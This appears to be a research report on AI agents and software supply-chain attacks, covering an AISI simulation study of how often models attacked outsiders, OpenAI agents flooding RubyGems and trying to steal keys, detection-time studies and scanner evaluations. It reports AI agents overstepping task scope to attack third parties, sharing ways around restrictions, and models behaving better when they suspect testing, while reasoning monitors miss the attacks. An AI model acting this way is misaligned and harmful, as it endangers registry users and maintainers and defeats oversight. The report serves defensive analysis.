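The quality of the reasoning matters to defenders because some monitors read it. Anthropic found that a monitor that examines a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions while the agent is working, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. AISI also recommends strict limits on what a test environment can reach, which would work whatever the agent wrote.

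### Attack rates in 100 simulated scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios. These were separate from the replays and did not test the effect of saying that a target was real. In each scenario, a model received a cybersecurity challenge with a named target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far it went towards attacking somebody outside the challenge. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason models gave when they didn't.

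| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
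| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models, including models from both companies, made at least one attempt. Mythos 5 did so far more often than the others.

The last column makes the low rates less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, but mostly because of practical difficulties it anticipated in its reasoning. A more capable successor might overcome them, and the rate did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because many of its runs ended early. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

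GPT-6 Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were made up. It might have behaved differently on the real internet. AISI still counts the attacks as a failure, because the targets were outside the scope of the task even within the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the responses were made up in 24% of its runs, and the other models rarely did.

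A low rate of starting attacks also does not guarantee that a model will abandon one already in progress. In AISI's replay of the incident, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued what Mythos 5 had begun, even in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared that did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

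### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Anthropic and AISI agree that the Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. In Anthropic's replays, newer models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. The two organisations disagree about how much of the drop came from better training.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic's September assessment offers some direct evidence. When the company added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a test it had not trained on. The stated reasons in AISI's table also fit this explanation, since the newer Claude models mostly declined because an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

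AISI notes that the newer models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse when it does not, and its stated concern about harm would look the same in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, though they do not claim that awareness of testing explains all of it.

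The rates also vary widely between tests. In a different simulated exercise that Anthropic built for its September assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The exercises differed in design and in what they counted, so neither set of figures is wrong. But the thirtyfold difference for Opus 5 is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as the chance of an attack in real use. Every test so far has produced the same ranking, with Mythos 5 the worst of the Claude models.

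Researchers could learn more from tests that are harder for models to recognise, and AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. It has also agreed to share the records of the incident with METR for an independent review. In July the model wrongly described a real developer as simulated. For now, AISI recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated.

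## The RubyGems packages of May 2026 attributed to OpenAI agents

In May 2026, two months before the UK test, AI agents published more than 2,000 packages on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. Defenders noticed the packages on the day they began to appear, but thought human attackers were responsible. Four months passed before anyone publicly connected the packages to OpenAI. Outsiders had little more than the packages themselves to study, whereas the UK investigators could read their agent's instructions and reasoning.

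### Four days without new accounts

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, reconstructed most of this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | An OpenAI agent uploads the earliest known package |
| 8 May | The first package with "oai" in its name appears |
| 11–12 May | Agents submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems stops accepting new accounts |
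| 13 May | RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped and removes more than 500 malicious packages |
| 16 May | RubyGems reopens sign-ups |
| 26–27 May | Agents publish 5 more packages |
| 18 June | Agents publish another 83 |

The security company Mend.io, which helps protect RubyGems, described the response in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mend.io's scanner flagged more than 120 new packages on 11 May. Maciej Mensfeld, who works at Mend.io and belongs to the RubyGems security team, removed them and then looked into how one actor could publish so many. A flaw in how RubyGems handled accounts had made it possible. Mensfeld wrote a fix, but thousands more accounts appeared before it took effect, so RubyGems closed sign-ups.

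RubyGems blamed its suspension of new registrations on an "ongoing DDoS attack" (a flood of traffic that overwhelms a service) in a notice to users, preserved in IsDown's *Temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, RubyGems planned to reopen registrations after tightening the limits on how fast anyone could create accounts and turning on a firewall.

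Mend.io reported "tens of thousands" of packages, about ten times as many as Kitts and colleagues found. Mend.io published its figure during the clean-up, so it may have been a rough early estimate, but nobody seems to have reconciled the two counts.

### Why it looked like a human attack

Mensfeld announced a "major malicious attack" on 12 May, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind it. SecurityWeek attributed the packages to "threat actors" using bot accounts. Some packages carried exploits aimed at the registry instead of its users, and Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* treated the incident as an attack on the registry's staff.

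Two security companies drew conclusions about the attacker from the packages. Many of the packages contacted British government websites, and Mend.io concluded from this consistency that "Someone planned this." Socket named the campaign GemStuffer. In *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, Socket's researcher Edwards (2026) took one detail of the code as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship". Edwards also thought the attacker used several publishing keys so that the campaign could continue if RubyGems cancelled one.

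These conclusions would have been reasonable about a person, but a language model trained on a lot of Ruby code can also use the finer points of the language. Many agents with similar assignments would visit similar websites, and agents working through separate accounts would have separate keys even if nobody had planned it.

Edwards was much less sure about the purpose. The data was already public, so there was little reason to steal it. Edwards listed several possibilities, including registry spam, an experimental worm and an automated program using RubyGems to store web pages. The last is closest to the later explanation.

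The mistake probably didn't slow the clean-up much, since RubyGems had to remove the packages and repair the flaw no matter who was responsible. It mattered more afterwards, because if RubyGems had known in May whose agents they were, it could have asked OpenAI to stop them, which might have prevented the further packages in late May and June.

### The case for OpenAI

Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx already knew how OpenAI's agents appeared to outside observers. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) notes that all three had helped write a report, published a week earlier, about agents on disused wikis. According to a passage Willison quotes from that report, they had begun searching the internet for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack.

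The main wiki was a little-known German site. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that agents working on a timed web-research task had posted there to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own only after Reuters revealed the incident.

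Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was the first to discover that agents had probably also uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues followed this up and published their findings on 11 September. They examined the public packages and talked to RubyGems and RubyDoc.info, a Ruby documentation service that the agents had also affected. They had no access to the agents' reasoning, which is internal to OpenAI.

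The weakest evidence Kitts and colleagues give is that an AI seems to have written the packages. They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They acknowledge that this result does not point to OpenAI in particular. Such detectors can also be wrong, and a human criminal could easily have asked an AI to write the code.

The names point to OpenAI, though not conclusively. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact Gmail address beginning with "openai". Anyone could have used those names, including a prankster or someone trying to embarrass the company. But someone who wanted OpenAI blamed would presumably have drawn attention to the names, and the public reports in May did not link the packages to OpenAI.

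The files the agents were looking for are better evidence. The June agents tried to reach 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki. An impostor would have had to copy the habits of agents that the public did not hear about until September. But this overlap covers only the small June batch. The agents behind the May flood looked for different files, mostly from British local government, though Kitts and colleagues describe them as very similar in character to those the wiki agents sought.

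The methods help connect the May packages to the wiki. Kitts and colleagues found that 1,397 packages mentioned a web retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Anyone can use that service, but its appearance in so many packages is less likely to be a coincidence given that the tasks were also alike. Many packages also mentioned example.com, which the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post, but this is weak evidence because programmers commonly use that address in tests. The dates also fit, since Kitts and colleagues first saw OpenAI agents try to edit a public wiki on 11 May, the day the flood of packages began.

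Willison found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing part of the case. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, called the evidence circumstantial and noted that the researchers had said the same. The evidence was strong when taken together, because an innocent explanation would have to account for the names, the files and the methods at once.

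### What OpenAI and the registry said

OpenAI confirmed the incident on the day the report came out. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The company said this appeared to have happened during a training run and that it was in touch with RubyGems.

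The central claim therefore no longer depends on package names or an AI detector. But in its brief statement, OpenAI did not say how many of the packages came from its agents or mention the most serious allegation, that the agents had tried to steal keys from RubyGems users.

Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs the registry, had given its account in May. Edwards quotes its representative Marty Haught as calling the incident "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign" by newly registered accounts and saying that existing accounts, packages and installations were unaffected. After the September report, RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages, according to Constantin. That is reasonable, since a registry can see what an account uploads but not who or what is operating it.

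OpenAI was in a better position to know because it had records of what its agents did. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit headed by Von Arx, which understood from talking to people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. If that is true, Willison saw two possible explanations and considered both bad. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems.

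After one such incident, a developer can remedy either problem fairly simply by searching its records for contact with other outside services and warning any that its agents have affected. OpenAI says it is still reviewing what its agents did during training and evaluation.

### An ordinary task and an improper method

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the agents used the packages to move public web data. In May they collected meeting calendars and agenda pages from the websites of the London councils of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark. Constantin reports that in June they tested ways to reach a county dataset from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI told Reuters that these agents usually get assignments such as writing reports or filling in spreadsheets.

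Using a package registry to read a council's calendar seems odd. The most likely explanation is that the agents had a research task, could not open web pages directly, and found that they could reach them through RubyGems. OpenAI's remark that they used the registry "to access the internet" supports this. Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose this strategy or whether it worked.

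OpenAI's word "benign" may fit the agents' task but not their method. The agents ran their own code on RubyDoc.info's servers, and RubyGems went four days without new sign-ups because of their packages. Willison found a code comment in which an agent called its own work a "malicious crawler". The comment doesn't prove that the agent understood its work to be wrong, but it makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

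The attempt to steal keys could have done more damage than anything else in the incident. According to a security advisory (RubyGems, 2026), the older type of RubyGems key never expires and lets its holder publish new versions of every package the owner maintains. With such a key, an agent could have reached people through software they already trusted, as the npm worms did. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents obtained any keys. The agents tried to use a flaw that was new at the time, and defenders later found and repaired it independently. Maintainers can remove the remaining risk by deleting old keys and switching to trusted publishing.

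### Finding the packages and finding the publisher

Security companies correctly identified the packages as malicious long before anyone had publicly identified the publisher. On 7 July, the public database OSV listed one of the "oai" packages as malicious in entry *MAL-2026-8187* (2026). The package's name contained a clue to its origin, but the attribution came two months later.

Once a registry knows that a package is harmful, it can protect users without knowing who wrote it. To learn who controls the account, the registry needs evidence from outside the package, and a new account offers very little. Outsiders could attribute these packages to OpenAI's agents because the agents had scattered "oai" through them and used the same methods elsewhere, but an agent that was trying to hide might do neither. AI developers can make attribution less dependent on such clues by recording what their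 agents publish and checking those records whenever a registry reports an attack.

The volume of packages made this incident easy to notice. The few packages from before 11 May drew no public alarm at the time, and the 83 in June did not lead to another suspension of sign-ups. A registry that checks only for surges in uploads could miss an agent that publishes a single package, so it also needs to scan each upload, as Mend.io and Socket do.

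The campaign provides almost no evidence about whether an AI can get people to install its software. Many of the packages had names that looked like random letters and digits, they did nothing useful for anyone else, and Edwards found that many had few or no downloads. The single package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI did reach other people's machines, so the number of uploads is a poor guide to the number of installs. The RubyGems agents opened accounts and published on a large scale, apparently without anyone asking them to. They did not have to make a useful program or attract users, because their aim was to use the registry itself to store data and reach the web.

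## How long harmful software went unnoticed, and who found it

In the cases so far, the harmful software went undetected for between a few minutes and about a year and a half. The table leaves out the September 2025 npm worm, whose start date is unclear, and the malicious pull request to myNetwork, which never reached users. "Time earning trust" is how long the attackers did harmless work, or waited, before they distributed anything harmful.

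| Software | Time earning trust | First distribution | Public discovery | Time undetected | Users exposed | Who noticed, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Master and four other extensions | About 6 years | Mid-2024 | December 2025 | Nearly 18 months | 300,000 | Koi, because several extensions behaved oddly |
| SolarWinds Orion | None | March 2020 | December 2020 | About 9 months | Up to 18,000 customers | FireEye, while investigating its own break-in |
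| event-stream | About 1 month | 5 October 2018 | 20 November 2018 | 46 days | 8 million downloads | Users, after an unexplained warning message |
| The Great Suspender | About 4 months | October 2020 | Early November 2020 | At most 5 weeks | 2 million | Users, because an update did not match the public code |
| XZ Utils | 28 months | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days | Mostly users of test versions of Linux | Freund, because logins were slow |
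| RubyGems packages from AI agents | None | 5 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 7 days | Few downloads | Mend.io's scanner, during a flood of uploads |
| LiteLLM | None | March 2026 | Same day | 1 hour 19 minutes | 119,000 downloads | Users, who reported it to PyPI |
| axios | None | 31 March 2026, 00:21 UTC | About 01:00 | About 40 minutes | At most about 1.7 million downloads | Outsiders, who posted on the project's page |
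| agent-framework | None | 17 November 2026, 20:35 UTC | By 21:13 | At most 38 minutes | About 200 downloads | Security companies' scanners |

The user numbers are only rough, since one build server may download the same package many times. The LiteLLM figures come from PyPI, which says the harmful versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. Daniel Hnyk's figures were much lower, at 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, and PyPI does not explain the difference. On PyPI's timeline, a one-hour cooldown would not have blocked the attack, but a 12-hour one would have.

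Counting the time an attacker spends earning trust as part of the time undetected can be very misleading. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, by daniakash, lists 21 incidents and gives XZ an exposure of more than two years. For nearly all of that time, Jia Tan's contributions were harmless and there was no backdoor to find.

### Larger samples

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied harmful packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019. The researchers identified 469 but could obtain the code of only 174, since registries usually delete such packages. They took upload dates from a service that monitors new releases and discovery dates from public advisories. The mean time between upload and discovery was 209 days, and the median was 67. The longest was 1,216 days, for an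 abandoned package that somebody had taken over.

The mean is three times the median because a few long cases pull it up. Suppose defenders find seven harmful packages after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 400 days. The median is 3 days, but the mean is 420 ÷ 7 = 60 days, longer than six of the seven packages lasted. Without the 400-day package, the mean would be about 3.3 days. The median is therefore the better guide to a typical case, but the mean still matters to defenders because that one package accounts for 400 of the 420 days on which users were at risk.

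Ohm and colleagues' sample is also less varied than its size suggests. They found that 157 of the packages belonged to 21 groups that shared code or depended on one another, so the sample represents roughly 38 separate efforts. Also, 61% of the packages were new and had names resembling those of popular packages, so most of the sample is little use for studying software that people already trusted.

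*N-Day Hijack* (2023), by the security company JFrog, covers only six trusted packages, all popular and all hijacked between October 2021 and December 2022. It gives detection times of "a few hours" for two packages, two days for two more, and five and eight days for the others. It doesn't calculate averages, but if "a few hours" means four, the median is 2 days and the mean about 2.9. Some of the dates on the page conflict by a week or a year, but the detection times don't depend on them. JFrog recommends waiting 14 days before installing a new version and sells a product that can enforce the delay.

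Other small collections look similar. Eight of the ten attacks examined by William Woodruff, an advocate of cooldowns, had windows of less than a week, according to *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026). A seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 of the 21 incidents in daniakash's list. Woodruff and daniakash both chose incidents by hand, and daniakash acknowledges picking the ones developers were most likely to have heard of.

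The newest study is by Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, who presented it in October. Tassio combined detection times for malicious npm packages from GitHub's Advisory Database with download figures and concluded that an eight-day wait significantly improves security with few drawbacks. The published abstract gives no sample size, median or mean, so the result can't yet be compared directly with the 67 days that Ohm and colleagues found.

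### What the figures cannot show

All of these studies count only harmful software that somebody has discovered, so nobody knows how much remains. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole login details for Amazon's cloud and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Any study made before late 2024 would have missed it. New scanners keep finding more. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that one scanner found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, which users had downloaded 39,420 times in three months. PyPI confirmed and removed all of them.

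Survival analysis partly solves this problem by treating a case that hasn't ended as one that has lasted at least until today, instead of leaving it out. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) applied the method to Chrome extensions that broke the store's rules, including some that were still available. The median time from the release of the offending version to its removal was 282 days for malicious extensions and 581 days for all rule-breaking extensions. These figures include any delay between discovery and removal, so they overstate the time undetected. They also exclude extensions that nobody has recognised as harmful.

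Start and end dates are often uncertain. JFrog says the sabotage of node-ipc, an npm package, took eight days to detect, while daniakash's list gives its exposure as "Weeks+". Ohm and colleagues used the date of the public advisory, which may come well after somebody first noticed a problem. It isn't clear when WeTab, the largest of the ShadyPanda extensions, became harmful.

Package counts can also mislead. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* reports 394,877 new malicious packages in that quarter, nearly 89% of the year's total, and attributes the surge largely to a single automated campaign. An average detection time for all of that year's malicious packages would mostly reflect how quickly defenders found that one campaign.

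Some software also gets far more attention than the rest. Of the 188,550 malicious packages that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had identified by May 2026, all but 12 were on npm. That probably reflects where Amazon was looking, since PyPI dealt with more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Popular packages have more users who might notice something odd and more companies scanning each release, so the short times in JFrog's sample may not hold for a package with forty users.

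Past detection times are also an uncertain guide to how well a cooldown would work if everyone used one. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) points out that Woodruff's ten attacks all happened while most people updated quickly.

### Has detection become faster?

Defenders may now be detecting hijacks of popular npm packages faster, but the evidence is only three cases. In 2021, they took a few hours to detect the hijacks of ua-parser-js and coa, two of the packages in JFrog's study. In 2026, they took about 40 minutes to detect the hijack of axios. The full set of figures shows a much larger drop, from a median of 67 days in the 2015–2019 sample to about two days in JFrog's and less than an hour for axios and agent-framework. That comparison is less fair because the older sample consists mostly of obscure imitations, while the later cases are well-known packages.

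The average detection time for recent attacks also looks shorter than it is, because the attacks that take longest to find are still undiscovered. Suppose ten attacks begin every year, and defenders always find eight of them after one day and the other two after three years. Somebody studying the attacks of 2022 today would know about all ten and calculate a mean of about 220 days. For 2026, they would know about only eight and calculate a mean of one day, so detection would seem to have become much faster even though it hadn't changed.

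Registries have become faster at responding once someone reports a problem. Socket says that before 2023, when people could reach PyPI's administrators only by e-mail, some malicious packages stayed online for months. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) found that, excluding seven responses that took more than two weeks, PyPI completed most within about eight hours. PyPI (2025) says it handled 66% of 2025 reports within four hours, 92% within a day and all within four days. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that response time matters only after somebody has detected the malware.

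Another explanation for the short times is that the fast cases are a different kind of attack, and the table supports this. In the three fastest cases, an outsider published a release that the real maintainers had not made, and the code was designed to get passwords or control of the machine. In all four cases where the attackers first earned trust or waited, the harmful code lasted for weeks or months. A participant in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a discussion of Woodruff's proposal, calls a malicious maintainer "the nightmare scenario" because that person's opportunity to attack has no natural end. The same participant suspects that the most severe types of attack are also by far the rarest, but has no firm numbers.

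There are exceptions in both directions. The maintainers of three of JFrog's six packages sabotaged them as a protest, and people noticed within two to eight days. Two of these packages, colors and faker, went into an endless loop and stopped thousands of projects from working. The package that stole Amazon logins went unnoticed for more than three and a half years. How long harmful software goes unnoticed therefore depends less on who the attacker is than on whether anyone is watching the software and whether its effects are visible.

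Detection times depended more on the kind of attack than on any general improvement, because attacks that had long gone unnoticed kept coming to light in 2024 and 2025. Monitoring works best for new releases of popular packages on large registries. It is weaker for little-used packages, for extensions after people have installed them, and for updates from a maintainer or company that everyone trusts. Registries and stores can monitor these better by rescanning what they already host whenever their scanners improve, and by checking every update as carefully as a first submission. Ohm and colleagues also expected searches for reused code to help, since 90% of the packages they studied were linked to at least one other.

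### Who finds harmful software, and what would help them

Ordinary users and engineers discovered the harmful code in event-stream, The Great Suspender and XZ, and none of them was looking for an attack when they noticed the first sign. Security companies and their scanners have found more of the recent cases. Endor Labs detected the harmful agent-framework releases, and Heffner reports on a personal blog that Socket flagged the axios compromise after about six minutes.

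People still help find harmful packages on the large registries. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, through a button that it added in 2024. These reports go to the registry, so an attacker who controls the project can't delete them, whereas the axios attacker did delete reports. PyPI also gives extra weight to reports from trusted security researchers, and it automatically quarantines a package that gets enough of them. It quarantined telnyx, which was hit by the same campaign as LiteLLM, in this way 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. More trusted reporters would probably shorten that delay.

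PyPI has a small staff for its workload. Its only full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, relies on a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, while users create between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects a month. Funding more staff would help, and so would scanners that raise fewer false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised only about two false alarms. In another trial, *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 packages as malicious, and reviewers confirmed 113. Most of the false alarms were demonstration packages that users had uploaded as tests.

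npm now scans packages for malware before users can install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), published on 28 July, says that the check usually takes about five minutes and can end in publication, manual review or a block. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but argues that npm has probably just moved its existing scanner, which had let several worms through. A week after the announcement, Endor Labs (2026) counted harmful versions of hundreds of npm packages in the August worm outbreak. Either the scanner missed them or npm had not yet switched it on; the announcement gave no start date. OpenSourceMalware wants npm to publish how much malware the scanner catches and how often it blocks legitimate packages, so that outsiders can judge whether it works.

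Finding a harmful package doesn't protect everyone if people can still download copies elsewhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are servers that copy PyPI's contents for other users. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) describes the same problem in Go, a programming language whose packages usually reach users through a Google service that keeps its own copies. In one test, that service still offered all 74 malicious versions whose repositories had disappeared from GitHub. Operators of mirrors and download services can prevent this by deleting a package as soon as its original host removes it for being harmful.

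Shared reports make harmful packages easier to delete. GitHub's malware warnings used to cover only npm, and extending its own detection to other registries would have taken years, according to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. GitHub now imports reports from the Open Source Security Foundation's public collection, and its warnings cover eight package ecosystems. Amazon adds its findings to the same collection, so a harmful package that Amazon discovers can trigger a warning to GitHub's users.

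## Which checks would catch harmful software written by an AI

No single check would have stopped every attack described so far. The table compares five kinds of check across eight cases. "Yes" means the check would have caught or blocked the harmful software, "partly" means it would have helped, and "no" means it would not have applied or the software would have passed it. These verdicts assume that somebody had the check in place and acted on the result. "Access limits" covers restrictions on what a program, account or AI agent can reach. The table omits the change to Fedora's installer because nobody has shown that it was harmful.

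| Case | Signing and provenance | Reproducible builds | Auditing and review | Seven-day cooldown | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | Partly. The signature was valid, but a hardened build system might have kept the intruders out. | Yes. An outsider's rebuild would not have matched the released file. | No. The source was clean, and the backdoor went unnoticed on well-defended networks. | No. Discovery took about nine months. | Partly. Servers without internet access were safe. |
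| XZ Utils | No. Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases. | Partly. Somebody would have had to build from both the archive and the repository. | Partly. A second reviewer could have questioned code that Tan added alone. | No. Discovery took 34 days. | Yes. Cutting XZ's link to the SSH server would have defeated the backdoor. |
| event-stream | No. The maintainer had given the volunteer publishing rights. | Yes. The harmful dependency contained code missing from its public source. | Partly. A dependency only a month old deserved a closer look. | No. Discovery took 46 days. | Partly. Code for handling data streams had no need to read a wallet's keys. |
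| The Great Suspender | No. The new owner controlled the store account. | Yes. The store version did not match the public code. | Partly. Reviewers could have questioned the new permission but could not see the code on the outside server. | No. The harmful version was available for weeks. | Partly. Without the new permission, the extension could not have changed web requests. |
| axios | Partly. The harmful versions had no matching release on GitHub. | Yes. The project had published no source that would produce those files. | Yes. A scanner flagged the attack within minutes. | Yes. npm removed both versions within three hours. | Partly. npm has since blocked installation scripts by default. |
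| Malicious ClawHub skills | No. A signature would not have shown what the instructions did. | No. The published instructions were already harmful. | Yes. Koi's audit found 341 of them. | Partly. Waiting helps if somebody reports the skill in time. | Partly. A machine with fewer saved passwords would have lost less. |
| Pull request to myNetwork | No. Nobody had released anything. | No. The harmful code was in the proposed source. | Yes. A student tested the code and the maintainer refused it. | No. The code never reached a release. | Yes. Without open internet access, the agent could not have contacted GitHub. |
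| RubyGems packages | No. The agents published through newly opened accounts. | No. The packages contained what the agents had written. | Yes. A scanner flagged more than 120 on the first day of the flood. | Partly. RubyGems removed more than 500 within about two days. | Partly. Tighter limits on new accounts would have slowed the flood. |

Signing and provenance do badly here partly because nobody publishes a post-mortem when a signature check rejects a file that somebody altered on its way to the user. Access limits do well partly because the column covers many different measures. Auditing and review caught the harmful code in both cases where an AI agent is known to have written it, but one case involved more than 2,000 packages, and the other attack failed because a student happened to look.

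### Whether the author matters

Signing, provenance and reproducible builds give the same result whether a person or an AI wrote the code, as long as the underlying cryptography holds. If an AI agent had written every line that Jia Tan contributed to XZ, Tan's signature would still have been valid, and two honest builds from Tan's archive would still have matched.

These checks reveal tampering, but they don't reveal a publisher's intentions or whether an account has been stolen. For example, an attacker could log in with a password that a developer had reused on another site, then publish a malicious version from the developer's trusted account (RubyGems, 2026).

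A cooldown depends on the author only indirectly. An AI author would matter if its code took defenders longer to recognise.

Scanners and human reviewers have to judge behaviour, which is harder. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what code can do from what its author wants it to do. The same command can start an ordinary build script or give a stranger control of the machine, so its purpose isn't clear from the command alone. People therefore also look at the documentation, the project's history and the contributor's reputation, but an AI can produce all of these in large quantities with little effort.

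Access limits, such as blocking a program from opening a folder, work the same whether a person or an AI wrote the program. But people decide how much access to grant, and OpenClaw's users granted a lot because the assistant was useful. If AI-written programs are more useful, people may give them more access too.

### What Amazon has observed

Defenders used to catch many malicious packages by their broken English, thin documentation, or functions repeated from one package to another. Generative AI removes many of these signs, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026 and corrected in August. An attacker can now generate thousands of lines of tidy, well-documented code, along with a plausible project history and an invented maintainer. Searches for reused code, which Ohm and colleagues had expected to help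 defenders, will find less if an AI writes each version from scratch.

Amazon also reports that some attackers publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before misusing it. This resembles the scenario in which an AI gains access through software people want, but Amazon is describing human groups and does not say how many of these packages an AI wrote.

The post gives no counts or rates for AI-assisted attacks, and Amazon has a commercial interest because it sells a scanner. The main finding is that attackers got in by deceiving a maintainer in three of four attacks on npm packages, including the one on axios. Amazon does not credit AI with their success. It attributes all four attacks to one North Korean group, with "medium confidence".

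The RubyGems incident supports part of Amazon's argument. Socket's researcher drew the wrong conclusion about the author because the code was good, but Mend.io's scanner still detected the packages.

This favours tools that examine what a package does over those that look for a familiar style. One of the best tools that Guo and colleagues tested was Datadog's GuardDog, which follows data from sensitive places on a computer to the network. By contrast, a statistical detector's success rate fell from 87% on malicious packages from 2021 to 39% on those from 2023. Malicious packages had become simpler and more like ordinary ones, so the patterns the detector had learned were out of date. Detectors of that kind need regular retraining, whether or not attackers use AI.

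### Detection rates of AI reviewers

Defenders also use AI to detect malicious software, and its success depends heavily on how they set it up. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Two of the tools, SocketAI and IntelGuard, used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description, had the model judge each package from its code alone and then critique its own conclusions. It found 44% of the malicious packages. IntelGuard found 94% after first giving the model similar examples from more than 8,000 reports on known threats.

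In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models missed few malicious packages but raised many false alarms. In 51% of the set-ups, most of the packages they flagged were harmless. The sample had only 10 malicious packages, so the exact scores mean little. In a larger test, the models had to name the specific features that made a package malicious, and they missed 59% of those features. Ryan and colleagues recommend using AI to decide which packages a person should examine. Both tests used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

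Datadog reviews changes to its own software with an AI system called BewAIre, which Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious. The stronger model can look up a contributor's history or check a dependency against lists of known threats. Adding the stronger model reduced false alarms from 17 to none on 690 test changes. The reported accuracy of 99.86% implies one error, which must have been a malicious change that the system missed.

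| System | Malicious packages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard (AI with examples) | 93.8% | 1.5% of harmless packages |
| SocketAI (AI without examples) | 44.4% | 0.7% of harmless packages |
| GuardDog (fixed rules) | 89.9% | 2.5% of harmless packages |
| BewAIre (two AI stages) | 95.5% | "Low", with no figure for packages |

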